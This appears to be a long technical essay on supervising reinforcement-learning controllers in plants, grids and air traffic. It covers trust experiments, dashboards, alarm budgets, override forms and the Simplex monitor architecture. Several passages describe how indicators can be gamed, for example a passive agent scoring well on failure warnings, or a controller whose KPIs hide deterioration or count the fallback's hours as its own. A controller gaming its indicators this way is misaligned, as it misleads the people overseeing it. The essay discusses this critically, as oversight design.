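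Whether a pair of rates is good enough depends on what each kind of error costs. If rejecting a right recommendation loses €50 of savings and accepting a wrong one does €1,000 of damage, the careful operator's 8 wrong rejections and 5 wrong acceptances cost 8 × 50 + 5 × 1,000 = €5,400. Rejecting everything, including the 80 right recommendations, would cost only 80 × 50 = €4,000, so the plant would do better with the controller switched off. If accepting a wrong recommendation does €500 of damage instead, the careful operator's errors cost €2,900, which is less than €4,000, so the controller is worth having.

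### When the measures disagree

The experiment with P30 took place in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. Chemical-engineering students dealt with three faults in runs of 15 to 18 minutes. All the students had an alarm list and on-screen procedures. One group also had a box that showed the probable cause of the fault and recommended what to do.

Two programs produced the advice. A probabilistic model, built largely from the plant's physical equations, chose the action and a range for the setting, and an RL agent then picked an exact value. For one fault, the model gave a range of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour for the nitrogen flow, and the RL agent picked 5.6. If the RL value fell outside the range, the software discarded it. Students who followed the advice were therefore relying mostly on the probabilistic model, and the experiment can't show how much the RL agent contributed.

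Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, report what appears to be the same experiment, with 48 participants where Abbas and colleagues count 47. The two articles should count as one piece of evidence. Mietkiewicz and colleagues give the average time the students took to make their first move (usually switching a control to manual) and to set the right value:

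| Fault | First move, no advice (s) | First move, with advice (s) | Right value, no advice (s) | Right value, with advice (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
| Temperature control, many alarms | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

With advice, the students made their first move clearly faster for the pressure and nitrogen faults, and set the right value significantly faster for the nitrogen fault. For the temperature fault, the hardest of the three, neither difference was statistically significant. Abbas and colleagues also report that the advised group's settings were closer to the expert's, but the consequences for the plant, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups.

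After each run, students answered a ten-item questionnaire about their own awareness of the plant, and no item differed significantly between the groups. The researchers also interrupted the runs to ask students what was happening and what would happen next. The advised group scored significantly lower overall on these questions, a difference in awareness that the questionnaire alone would have missed.

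The abstract of Abbas and colleagues' article says the advice increased awareness, but the results and discussion report a decrease, which is consistent with the live questions. Both articles also say the advice reduced workload. However, on the standard workload questionnaire, only frustration, one of the six items, was significantly lower with advice, and the overall score was not.

Trust ratings can conflict in the same way. *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration Through Off-Policy Evaluation* (Singh, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) uses MATB-II, a NASA simulation in which one person does four jobs at once: follow a target with a joystick, watch gauges, keep two fuel tanks within range and answer radio calls. A software agent can take over one job at a time.

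Nineteen people (average age 23) each completed two sessions of about 52 minutes. One session used a rule-based agent that stepped in when it estimated the person was overloaded. The other used either an RL agent trained on earlier recordings or a version of it that kept learning during the session.

| | Rule-based | RL | RL that kept learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, rated during the session (1–5) | 3.04 | 3.54 | 3.20 |
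| "I trust the AI", rated afterwards (1–5) | 3.42 | 3.33 | 3.40 |
| "The AI works reliably", rated afterwards (1–5) | 3.52 | 3.11 | 3.90 |
| Gauge failures (%) | 19.5 | 15.6 | 26.6 |
| Fuel failures (%) | 5.4 | 10.2 | 11.1 |
| Radio failures (%) | 24.4 | 25.5 | 18.1 |

Participants gave the plain RL agent the highest trust ratings during the sessions but the lowest ratings for both trust and reliability afterwards. Singh and colleagues conclude in one place that the learning agent increased trust and in another that the plain RL agent consistently scored best on trust. The later trust ratings differ by less than a tenth of a point, and only about half the participants rated each RL agent, so these ratings probably show no real difference.

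People rated the learning agent the most reliable, which is odd because they missed the most gauge warnings and had the most trouble with fuel when working with it. However, the failure rates describe the person and the agent together. Each agent did the jobs it took over almost perfectly, so most failures must have happened in jobs it had left to the person. An agent's skill therefore lay in choosing when to help and with which job.

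No agent was best at every task. A participant whose trust had good resolution, in Lee and See's sense, would have trusted the rule-based agent with the fuel, the plain RL agent with the gauges and the learning agent with the radio, but a single trust score can't show these differences.

Neither experiment yields both *A* and *B*. In MATB-II, the agent decided which job to automate, so the trust ratings can't be compared with people's choices to use it. Abbas and colleagues logged how far students departed from the RL agent's values, but treated those values as the best possible throughout. Their data can therefore be used to study whether people accept good advice, but hardly at all to study whether they notice when advice is bad.

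### From explanation to better use

Much of the case for explaining RL controllers rests on three linked claims: explanations help operators understand the controller, understanding it makes them trust it more, and trusting it makes them use it better. Singh and colleagues follow part of this reasoning when they recommend explainable AI as a way to increase trust, although they tested no explanations.

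Explanations may plausibly improve understanding, but the evidence is thin. The user studies of reward decomposition described earlier gave this idea only qualified support. In the control room, students who rated the AI as more explainable also did better on the live awareness questions. But this is a correlation, and students who understood the plant well may have found the advice easier to follow.

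The comparison between the two groups suggests the opposite. The advised students were given a reason, the probable cause of the fault, but knew less about what the plant was doing. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the students who had to work through the procedures took longer but learned more. Since the box gave the reason and the instruction together, the instruction may have been what reduced the advised students' understanding. A fair test of the reason's effect would give one group the instruction alone and another the instruction with its reason.

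Understanding a controller better should not always raise an operator's trust in it. An operator who learns that a controller's simulator underestimates how cold the water gets ought to trust the controller less. If explanations raised trust whatever they revealed, that trust would be unwarranted by Jacovi and colleagues' test. In MATB-II, the plain RL agent had the highest score for "I was able to understand why things happened" (3.77, against 3.52 for the rule-based agent) and the lowest for "I trust the AI". Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that trust follows understanding.

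According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a team from the Japanese chemical company ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa checked the RL controller's behaviour against plant data and their own knowledge of the process. If its actions were hard to explain or the energy savings were unclear, they trained it further before anyone had to trust it. Using explanations to decide whether a controller needs more training seems better than using them to reassure operators about one that the owner has already decided to install.

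Abbas and colleagues found that students who trusted the AI more also reacted faster, and the correlation held after they corrected for testing many relationships. This may not mean that trust led to better use of the AI. The students were asked about trust after all three runs, so they may have trusted the advice because it had worked for them. Reacting faster is also an improvement only when the advice is right.

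In the temperature fault, the effort of following the RL agent's advice was probably a bigger obstacle than lack of trust. The agent's recommended values for the reactor swung up and down, so a student who trusted them would still have had to keep retyping them while handling a flood of alarms. The advised students' settings were less accurate than in the easier faults, and they reported a higher workload. Abbas and colleagues conclude that in such conditions it may be better either to let the controller act by itself or to leave the job entirely to the person.

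People may also use an algorithm more when they get some control over it, even if they understand it no better. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Participants forecast students' test scores, with a bonus for accuracy, and chose whether to use forecasts from a statistical model they knew was imperfect. About a third chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three quarters when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten points. In a follow-up, a limit of two points worked almost as well as a limit of ten.

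A plant could copy this by letting operators shift the controller's temperature setpoint by a degree. They might then leave it running on days when they would otherwise have switched it off. But the model and the information about it were the same in every experimental condition, so the extra use did not come from the model being more trustworthy. Allowing small adjustments could also make operators more willing to keep a bad controller. Forecasting test scores in a laboratory or online also differs greatly from running a boiler, where a bad adjustment affects the next several hours.

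### Trust that rests on tests

Air traffic control has a well-developed example of testing for trustworthiness, though so far with agents that don't use RL. At NATS, which provides air traffic control in the UK, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues adapted the five-month basic course for trainee controllers so that software could take its practical exam (*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, 2026). The course follows the national regulator's requirements.

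Agents practise on about 30 simulated exercises and are then tested on three half-hour exercises that their developers have not seen. An instructor watches each run and writes a report. A certified assessor reads the reports together and grades safety, controlling, planning and coordination as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. An agent must be satisfactory in all four. The exam leaves out radio communication and human factors, although human trainees are graded on both.

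Two prototypes took the exam in January 2025. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon searches for efficient routes by mathematical optimisation. Hawk was not satisfactory in any area, and Falcon was satisfactory only in coordination, which means handing aircraft to the next sector as agreed. The developers used the reports to revise Hawk, and in August it was satisfactory in everything except safety.

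The safety grades are the most instructive result for anyone who judges controllers by performance indicators. Aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and according to the assessors' comments, both agents maintained this separation. A dashboard that counted losses of separation would therefore have shown a perfect score of zero for both.

The course teaches trainees to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows, so that a slow pilot or a change in the wind doesn't cause a collision. The assessor noted one unsafe clearance by Hawk and six failures to ensure separation in this sense. A heating plant that stays warm only because demand happened to be low should be marked down for the same reason.

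Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently score each of 19 runs, some performed by human trainees and others by agents. The instructors' agreement, measured by Kendall's *W* on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.64. This is far above chance, but one instructor could still mark down a run that another wouldn't. The instructors were about as consistent in scoring agents as in scoring trainees.

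If an operator's trust rose when a controller passed such an exam and fell when it failed, that trust would be extrinsically warranted, even if the operator never saw an explanation. Nobody has shown that operators respond this way. The instructors and assessors judged the agents but did not work alongside them, so the results provide substantial evidence about trustworthiness but do not measure reliance. A pass would also cover only the conditions in the exam, which were simplified traffic in a fictional piece of airspace.

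### Professionals, students and the passage of time

Few participants in this research were professionals. Students used the AI adviser in the formaldehyde plant, and Dietvorst and colleagues recruited people in a university laboratory and online. Singh and colleagues' participants were young adults who rated their video game skills as average. The professionals at NATS were examiners. Professional operators worked with an RL controller only at ENEOS, where they reviewed its recommendations before it began to run by itself, but the evidence for this is a trade-press account of a company project, not an experiment.

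Students and professionals may well differ. Abbas and colleagues looked closely at six of the advised students. P30, the most familiar with industry, kept to the procedures, while the least familiar followed the AI and paid little attention to the procedures. Two students are too few to draw conclusions from, but experienced operators also have routines to fall back on, and might consult a new AI adviser less than these experiments suggest. They might also be better at spotting its mistakes.

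The other gap is that the longest of these sessions lasted under an hour, while an operator may work with the same controller for years. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, describe three ways reliance can change with use. People may accept advice more readily (automation bias), stop paying attention to it (alert fatigue), or learn when it is right. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

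They propose measuring several effects separately. Take some later moment, such as the end of a year. The *global effect* τ compares people who have had the advice all along with people who have never had it. The *immediate effect* δ compares people who get it for the first time that day with people who have never had it. The *habituation effect* Δ compares long-term users with first-time users, so that

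$$\tau = \delta + \Delta$$

Suppose that after a year, a crew with brand-new advice clears a fault 3 minutes sooner than a crew without any, and a crew that has had the advice all year clears it only 1 minute sooner. Then δ is 3, τ is 1 and Δ is −2. The advice still helps, but habit has reduced its benefit by two thirds. An experiment with newcomers, like the one in the formaldehyde plant, would come closer to measuring δ.

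A fourth comparison, the *skilling effect*, matters most for emergencies. It is the difference between people who have just lost the advice after long use and people who never had it. If the first crew now needs 4 minutes longer, its members have lost skill, and the owner will find this out when the controller fails. The advised students' lower awareness after only a few minutes is a reason to look for such an effect, but not evidence of one.

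To estimate all four, Wang and Baiocchi would give some people the advice throughout, give others none, and start or stop it for the rest at random times. A plant with enough shift crews could do this. Their method assumes the algorithm stays the same during the trial, so the engineers would have to freeze a controller that keeps learning. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a change in the results came from the crews or the controller.

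A plant could begin during a review phase like the one at ENEOS, logging whether the operator accepted each recommendation and later estimating, from plant data and the simulator, whether the recommendation was right. A good controller makes few mistakes, so *B* would be estimated from only a handful of cases. To get more cases, trainers could add deliberately wrong recommendations to simulator exercises, where accepting one does no damage, and count how many the operators catch.

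## What a dashboard should show and when it should interrupt

Operators can catch a wrong recommendation only if they have something to check it against. An ordinary plant display shows temperatures, valve positions, running machines and a list of alarms. That is enough to supervise a controller that follows written rules, because an operator who knows the rules can predict its next action. An RL controller has no such rules, so its *explanatory dashboard* must also show the current goal and weights, the chosen action and the best alternative, the expected KPIs and their uncertainty, the limits that apply, who is in control, and a log of past overrides.

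### One screen for a heating plant

Take the hypothetical heating plant from the section on reward functions. At 4.40 pm on a January afternoon, its RL controller starts a generator. The screen could look like this:

| Part of the screen | What it shows | The operator's question |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and weights | Production mode, 70 °C at the top of the heat store; €2 per kelvin-hour of shortfall, €3 per start | What did training reward? |
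| Action | Start the generator now | What is the controller doing? |
| Best alternative | Wait. Starting now should save €4.00 of energy and €1.50 of shortfall, and costs one extra start (€3.00) | Why this action? |
| Forecast | 71 °C at 6 pm, probably between 67 and 73 °C | What happens if I leave it alone? |
| Limits | Minimum runtime keeps the generator on until 7.40 pm; the old rules take over if the middle of the store falls below 45 °C | What would stop it? |
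| Control | RL controller, since 6.10 am | Who is in charge? |
| Override log | Two this week, both around 5 am, with the reasons given and the temperatures that followed | When have colleagues stepped in, and did it help? |

The weights have to be the ones the policy learned from, even if managers have since settled on others.

The action with the second-highest Q-value is often nearly the same as the controller's choice, such as starting the generator three minutes later, so showing it as the alternative doesn't help the operator. An operator who is considering an override would rather know what the old rules would do, since those rules take over if he switches the controller off.

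The range around the forecast should come from errors measured in the plant. At Darmstadt, a range based only on simulated runs would have greatly understated the error in the supply temperature forecast.

This screen deliberately omits input attributions such as SHAP, which mostly help developers find faults. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, report that the European aviation regulator EASA distinguishes explanations for developers, for the people using a system in operation, and for those who govern and maintain it afterwards. The override log serves the operator on shift and the people who review the controller later.

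### A shared interface for grids, railways and air traffic

AI4REALNET, an EU research project, is building an interface with several of these elements for people who run power grids, railways and air traffic. The project has a budget of just under €4 million and runs from October 2023 to March 2027. Its researchers come from universities, institutes and operating companies, including the French and Dutch grid operators RTE and TenneT.

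The interface, called InteractiveAI, grew out of an earlier project at the French research institute IRT SystemX, according to the institute's *Revolutionizing the supervision and control of critical systems*. Bessa's February 2026 presentation, *AINETUS*, shows four parts: a live, zoomable view of the network, a timeline with a history of events, notifications about risks, and suggestions that the operator can adopt. The software behind it includes RL agents and separate functions that try to predict when an agent will fail.

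The design principle is *hypervision*, which means gathering information from many applications in one place and organising it around tasks. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues argue that control-room staff currently have to prioritise and connect data from multiple screens themselves before making a decision. They distinguish three ways of dividing the work. The software can inform and advise while a person carries out every action, both can act in parallel, or the software can run the network by itself, with people able to take back control in small steps. Showing who is in charge is hardest when both act in parallel, because control may differ from one line or train to the next.

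TenneT's GridOptions, one of the first AI-based decision tools in a grid control room, shows how the first arrangement works in practice. It plans how to relieve overloaded power lines up to a day ahead, and is an optimiser, not an RL controller. According to *GridOptions Tool*, it produces several plans that trade grid security against complexity in different ways. Operators see the advantages and disadvantages of each, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. Leyli-abadi and colleagues expect this to reduce both misuse and disuse. They would also like operators to be able to enter their own plan and compare it with the tool's, and they want the tool to alert operators when it recommends a measure nobody has seen before. They list uncertainty estimates among the features still missing.

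AI4REALNET's evaluation plan has 62 KPIs and 12 scenarios, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, a summary on the European Commission's research portal, CORDIS, that covers the year to September 2025. Leyli-abadi and colleagues name several human indicators: trust, acceptance of the AI, user experience, the quality of joint decisions, and the balance of tasks between person and software. The project has also written protocols for measuring workload and trust while people use InteractiveAI.

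Most results published so far concern algorithms. For example, CORDIS reports that an agent trained to imitate good decisions outperformed deep RL agents, but it gives no trust or workload scores from operators. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* states that all results will come from two validation campaigns. Until those results are published, the 62 KPIs are a plan for testing whether the interface helps.

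### An operator made of arithmetic

A dashboard doesn't help an operator who is busy elsewhere, so the controller also needs a way to interrupt. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition on this problem that researchers from RTE and other institutions ran in 2021. It attracted 100 participants.

Each software agent had to run a simulated grid through 24 separate weeks in five-minute steps. It could reconfigure substations or change the output of power stations. A simulated opponent disconnected a line about once a day for two to eight hours. Lines also disconnected automatically if they stayed overloaded for too long, for example 15 minutes. If any customers lost power, the run for that week ended.

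Agents could also send an alarm when they had low confidence in their own actions, naming one of three regions of the grid. To stop them from sending alarms constantly, the organisers gave the operator an *attention budget* α:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \begin{cases}\alpha_t - 1 & \text{if the agent sends an alarm}\\[2pt] \min\!\big(3,\ \alpha_t + \tfrac{1.5}{288}\big) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A day has 288 steps, so the budget recovers by 1.5 a day up to a maximum of 3. An agent with a full budget can send three alarms in a row and must then wait 16 hours before sending another.

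The ideal alarm came 35 minutes before a blackout, which would give a person time to study the problem. Alarms less than 10 minutes ahead were too late to count, and alarms more than an hour ahead were too vague. For a valid alarm *m* minutes before the blackout, the published formula is

$$S = 100\left(1-\frac{|35-m|}{25}\right)F$$

where *F* is 1 if the agent named the right region and 0.67 if it didn't. A week without a blackout scored 100, and a blackout without a valid alarm scored −200. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid the other 70%.

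The scores that Marot and colleagues list for individual weeks don't fit this formula, but they fit a version with the fraction squared. For example, an alarm raised 45 minutes ahead but for the wrong region earned 56 points, while the published formula gives 40. The squared version gives a smaller penalty to alarms that are a few minutes off.

The two best agents did as follows:

| | xd_silly (first) | SupremaciaChina (second) |
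|---|---|---|
| Weeks without a blackout (of 24) | 16 | 16 |
| Blackouts with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with less than one alarm left | 1.5% | 10% |
| Alarm score | 51.9 | 31.2 |
| Operating score | 59.8 | 54.7 |

Both agents mixed learned parts with rules. The winner used a neural network to predict how actions would affect the load on the lines, searched up to four actions ahead, and simulated the most promising sequences. It raised an alarm only if it found no sequence that relieved the overload, and a rule stopped it from repeating an alarm too soon. The second agent used rules and simulation to choose actions from a curated list. Its alarms depended partly on rules and partly on a learned model that estimated whether an alarm was appropriate.

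Some of the good timing was luck. In two of the weeks that both agents lost, each sent its last alarm 35 to 45 minutes before the blackout and had no budget left for another. Marot and colleagues think the agents would probably have sent a later alarm if they could. The agents were also poor at locating the trouble. If the squared formula is right, only one of the nine valid alarms identified the correct region.

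No human operator took part. The formula for α stood in for the operator, and it didn't model how a person might read, misunderstand or act on an alarm. An alarm changed the budget and the score but had no effect on the grid. The results therefore show how well the agents could predict their own failures, but not whether a person would have trusted them more or prevented any blackouts.

The scoring also did not penalize most false alarms. An agent that avoided a blackout got its 100 points however many alarms it had sent that week. The winner averaged 0.63 alarms a day, so it must have sent around 80 over the days it kept the grid running. Five blackouts came with a valid warning. Some of the other alarms may have been for real dangers that the agent then dealt with, but an operator who responded to every alarm would have been interrupted mostly in weeks that ended without a blackout.

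Judging a controller by its warnings would be misleading. In an additional experiment, Marot and colleagues attached a simple alarm rule to two other agents, one that took corrective actions and one that did nothing, and ran both through 24 simulated months. Both agents failed in every month, but the passive agent gave valid alarms before 14 of its failures and the active one before only 10. With a better rule, which also simulated the loss of each line the opponent might attack, the figures were 21 and 13. A grid's failures are easier to predict when the controller does nothing to prevent them. With the better rule, a supplier could accurately advertise that the passive agent "announces 88% of failures in advance".

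A 2023 edition of the competition asked agents for narrower alerts, about particular lines whose loss they predicted they couldn't handle. It also deducted points for unnecessary alerts, which closed the gap in the 2021 scoring. Failure prediction has since become a separate component in AI4REALNET, and CORDIS credits graph neural networks, which learn from the grid's layout, with improving the predictions.

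### How many alarms, and how early

People who run process plants have more practical experience with alarms than AI researchers do. The American standard ISA-18.2 and the British guide EEMUA 191 treat about one alarm every ten minutes, or roughly 150 a day, as an acceptable long-term average for one operator. Twice that is about the most an operator can manage. More than ten alarms in ten minutes count as a *flood*, and operators can't be expected to deal with each one.

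The competition's limit of 1.5 alarms a day is a hundredth of the acceptable rate, but the two kinds of alarm involve different work. Most process alarms need a short response, such as checking a pump. An alarm from a grid agent requires a study that might take half an hour, so 1.5 of them could take 45 minutes. A heating plant with both kinds should count the minutes of operator attention needed for all alarms on the console. If ordinary alarms arrive every ten minutes, operators have almost no attention left for the RL controller's alarms, however few it sends.

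ISA-18.2 also defines an alarm as something that requires a timely response, which rules out many messages a dashboard designer might want to send. "The store will be too cold by 6 pm unless you start the boiler" is an alarm because the operator has to act before then. "Confidence is low" belongs on the screen next to the forecast, unless the operator can do something about it.

An alarm is worth the interruption when it prevents more damage on average than it costs. Suppose that an alarm costs €20 in time and distraction, a cold-supply failure costs €1,000, and a warned operator prevents half of failures. If the probability of failure is *p*, an alarm prevents €500 × *p* of damage on average, so it is worthwhile when *p* exceeds 4%. Up to 24 in every 25 alarms near that threshold would be false. Operators who learn this will start to ignore alarms and prevent a smaller share of failures,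 so the threshold will have to rise. If they prevented only one failure in ten, the threshold would be 20%. It therefore depends on how operators respond to alarms, which is a reason to measure their responses before setting it.

The timing follows from the equipment. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, use the term *Last Time To Decide* for the latest moment at which an action must begin in order to work:

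$$\text{last time to decide} = \text{deadline} - \text{lead time of the action}$$

If the heat store will reach its lower limit at 6 pm and the boiler takes 20 minutes to deliver heat, the last time to decide is 5.40 pm. An operator who needs 15 minutes to look into the problem has to hear about it by 5.25. Waiting until then is usually better than warning at 3 pm, because the forecast improves and fewer alarms are false. But the deadline depends on the remedy. If the boiler is out of service and the only alternative is to ask the factory to reduce production, which takes two hours, the operator has to know before 4 pm. The screen should show the time left to decide for each option still open. With equipment as fast as the fusion controller described earlier, the operator has no time to decide on any option, so an automatic fallback has to replace the alarm.

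A single fault can set off dozens of alarms, and advice helped the students in the formaldehyde experiment least in that situation. Grouping alarms by their probable cause should help, and is much of what hypervision is meant to do. But grouping them wrongly could hide a second fault, so the operator should be able to open the group and see each alarm.

### Explanations that are easy to accept

An operator who responds to an alarm still has to judge whether the controller is right. It seems natural to let her ask questions in plain language instead of searching through charts. The best available evidence on this comes from a related task, in which a classifier rather than an RL controller detects cyberattacks on drones.

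Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, divided 57 people evenly into three groups and had everyone judge the same 20 verdicts from a detection program, 14 of them right and 6 wrong. One group saw only the verdicts. The second also had a dashboard with SHAP values, charts of how each input affected the result, examples of what would have changed the verdict, and a tool for trying other inputs. The third could get the same material by asking a chatbot built on a large language model.

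| | No explanation | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the program | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Decided correctly | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Took the program's answer when it was right and they had first been wrong | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the program was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

People made better decisions with either kind of explanation than with none. But someone who accepted all 20 verdicts without reading them would have been right 70% of the time. The dashboard group did four percentage points better than that, and the conversation group did one point better.

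The averages also suggest that the explanations improved results by persuading people to accept more of the right verdicts, without helping them spot wrong ones. Assuming that participants simply accepted or rejected each verdict, the group without explanations accepted about 10.6 of the 14 right verdicts and rejected 1.8 of the 6 wrong ones. With the dashboard the figures were 13.0 and 1.8, and with the chatbot 13.0 and 1.2.

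The bottom row of the table falls much more steeply than this. It covers only cases in which a participant started with the right answer and the verdict was wrong. Each person had at most six such cases, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The statistical tests compared all three groups together and show that the groups differed, but none compared the dashboard with the chatbot directly. The case against conversation is therefore weaker than the 29% and 11% make it look.

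Participants rated the chatbot slightly more useful than the dashboard (4.10 against 3.90) and trusted both about equally (4.23 and 4.20). A plant that chose its interface by operator preference might well pick the one that made operators less careful. However, Nguyen and colleagues deliberately included wrong verdicts with high confidence and right ones with low confidence, so participants could not rely on the confidence figure. A dashboard with well-calibrated uncertainty ranges would give operators a clue that these participants didn't have. The participants had experience with AI but were not recruited as drone operators.

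Nguyen and colleagues suggest making it harder to agree with the AI when confidence is low, for instance by requiring the operator to match the AI's claim to a trend in a chart before confirming. They haven't tested this. In a heating plant, the screen could ask the operator to enter the temperature she expects at 6 pm before it shows the controller's forecast, so she would at least have formed her own opinion first. Doing this for every decision would use up the attention that the alarm limits are meant to protect, so it makes sense only for the few high-stakes decisions.

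Some explanations give the operator little to check. Mehmeti and colleagues trained an RL agent to steer one simulated aircraft across a square of airspace 40 nautical miles wide, with a circular no-fly zone in the middle. At every step the agent could turn the aircraft five degrees left or right, or keep it flying straight. A bar chart showed how sensitive the highest Q-value was to each of six inputs: the aircraft's two coordinates, its heading, its distance from the target, and the two coordinates of the no-fly zone's centre.

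When the agent was near the zone, the bars for the zone's coordinates were tallest, and when it was near the target, the bar for target distance was tallest. Mehmeti and colleagues interpret this as the agent shifting its priority from safety to reaching its goal. But the zone was always in the same place, so the network couldn't learn from training what would happen if the zone moved. The slope of the Q-value along an input that never varied can be almost anything, so tall bars for the zone's coordinates are poor evidence that the agent was attending to the zone.

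Even a correct chart of this kind would not show an air traffic controller why the agent turned left instead of right, which is the controller's main question. The chart shows what affects the value of the best action, but answering that question requires comparing two actions, as the heating plant's screen does. Mehmeti and colleagues plan to add reward decomposition and counterfactual explanations, which could provide this comparison. They say the display enhances trust, but they did not test it with controllers.

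### Good indicators in a drifting plant

An RL controller can hide a plant's deterioration by compensating for it. Suppose deposits slowly build up in a heat exchanger. Each time the supply temperature drops, the controller runs the pump faster to bring it back to 70 °C. The KPI for security of supply stays perfect for months, and the extra electricity use goes unnoticed because the winter is mild. On the first very cold day, the pump is already at full speed, and the supply temperature drops sharply within hours. Conventional loops hide faults in the same way, but an RL controller can compensate through several machines at once, which makes the pattern harder to notice.

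In the air traffic exam that Carvell and colleagues ran, a count of lost separations would have had the same weakness on a shorter timescale. In both cases the KPI records whether something went wrong, but not how small the remaining safety margin was.

A dashboard should therefore show the remaining margin beside the result: the pump's speed as a share of its maximum, or the hours of heat left in the store. It should also keep comparing what the controller's forecasts predicted with what the plant did. A small error that always points the same way is more informative than a large one that comes and goes, and a standard tool from quality control, the *cumulative sum*, picks it out:

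$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + e_t - k)$$

Here *eₜ* is the day's excess over the forecast and *k* is an allowance for harmless errors. Suppose forecasts of the pump's electricity use are normally within 2% of the measured figure, and an alarm goes off if a single day's use is more than 5% over the forecast. Deposits that add 1.5% would never trigger it. With *k* at 0.5%, the cumulative sum grows by about one percentage point a day and passes a threshold of 10 after about ten days. Crossing the threshold doesn't show whether the exchanger, the sensor or the forecast is at fault, but it gives a technician a reason to look while the pump still has spare capacity. If the engineers keep retraining the forecast on recent data, it will come to include the effect of the deposits and the errors will disappear, so they need to keep an old version running for comparison.

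The dashboard should also split every KPI by who was in control. Otherwise, if the controller hands the plant back to the old rules in every difficult hour, the rules' performance in those hours can count towards the controller's results. The number of hours spent in fallback would reveal this, especially if it rises from month to month. AI4REALNET measures how well its agents recover from simulated failures and cyberattacks, which is a good test of sudden trouble. Slow deterioration needs a separate test. For example, evaluators could simulate a heat exchanger that loses 1% of its capacity every week and record how long the crew takes to notice.

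## How a person or a simpler controller takes over

A crew that finds a fouled heat exchanger, or a controller making bad choices, needs a way to take over. An *override* replaces the RL controller's action with one chosen by a person or a simpler system. Most plants need several kinds, because each misses faults that another would catch.

### Six kinds of override

| Form | Who acts, and when | Protects against | Cannot catch |
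|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | A person, before every action | Actions that look wrong to an expert | Bad actions that look reasonable, and damage done while the plant waits for an answer |
| Veto | A person, in the time between an announcement and the action | The same errors, with less work | Anything announced while nobody is watching |
| Limits on setpoints | Software, at every action | Extreme values | Poor choices inside the limits, and harmful sequences of permitted actions |
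| Switch to manual | A person, at any time | Persistent bad behaviour that someone has noticed | Faults that develop faster than a person can respond |
| Automatic fallback | Software, when a reading crosses a threshold or a signal stops | Crashes, lost connections and measured violations | Anything no sensor measures, and faults in the fallback controller |
| Emergency stop | A person or a hard-wired device, in immediate danger | Harm from machinery that keeps running | Harm from stopping, such as a hospital without heat |

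Google stopped requiring staff to approve its AI system's cooling decisions in several of its data centres. From 2016, the system had recommended changes to the cooling and staff had decided whether to make them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned some useful practices from the system, but found that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort. The automatic system that replaced it makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day. A person who took two minutes to check each one would need nearly ten hours a day.

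A veto reduces the operator's work because the controller acts unless someone objects. It suits slow, infrequent actions, such as taking a boiler out of service for the night. However, the log looks the same whether the operator agreed or was away.

Limits on setpoints need no attention once they are in place, but they have drawbacks. Gamble and Gao deliberately confined their controller to a narrow operating range, and acknowledge that this gives up some energy savings. Limits can also conflict. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller with 59 limits on its actions, some chosen by the building managers. Several times, the limits together left no permitted action.

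The people who override a controller can also be wrong. The computer scientist Lui Sha counts human operators among the components that nobody can fully verify. His example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008) is a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves morphine by pressing a button. The pump as a whole has to be safe however often the patient presses it. For the same reason, a plant should keep its equipment interlocks active when an operator switches the RL controller off.

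### The Simplex architecture

Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* describes a general design for using a controller that nobody can verify. This design, the *Simplex architecture*, combines a complex controller that performs well, a simple one that engineers can verify, and a monitor that selects which of them runs the plant.

The monitor only has to check that the simple controller could still keep the plant safe after the complex controller's command is carried out. If so, the monitor lets the command through. It doesn't have to judge whether the command is good, which is often impossible. The Boeing 777 uses the same idea. Its normal flight controls are complex, while its secondary controls derive from those of the older 747, and Sha writes that the aircraft should always fly within the range that the secondary controls can stabilise.

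Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define this range precisely. Let β be the simple controller, *f(s, a)* the state that follows from action *a* in state *s*, and *U* the set of unsafe states. The *recoverable region R* is the largest set of states for which

$$s \in R \;\Rightarrow\; f(s,\beta(s)) \in R \qquad\text{and}\qquad R \cap U = \emptyset$$

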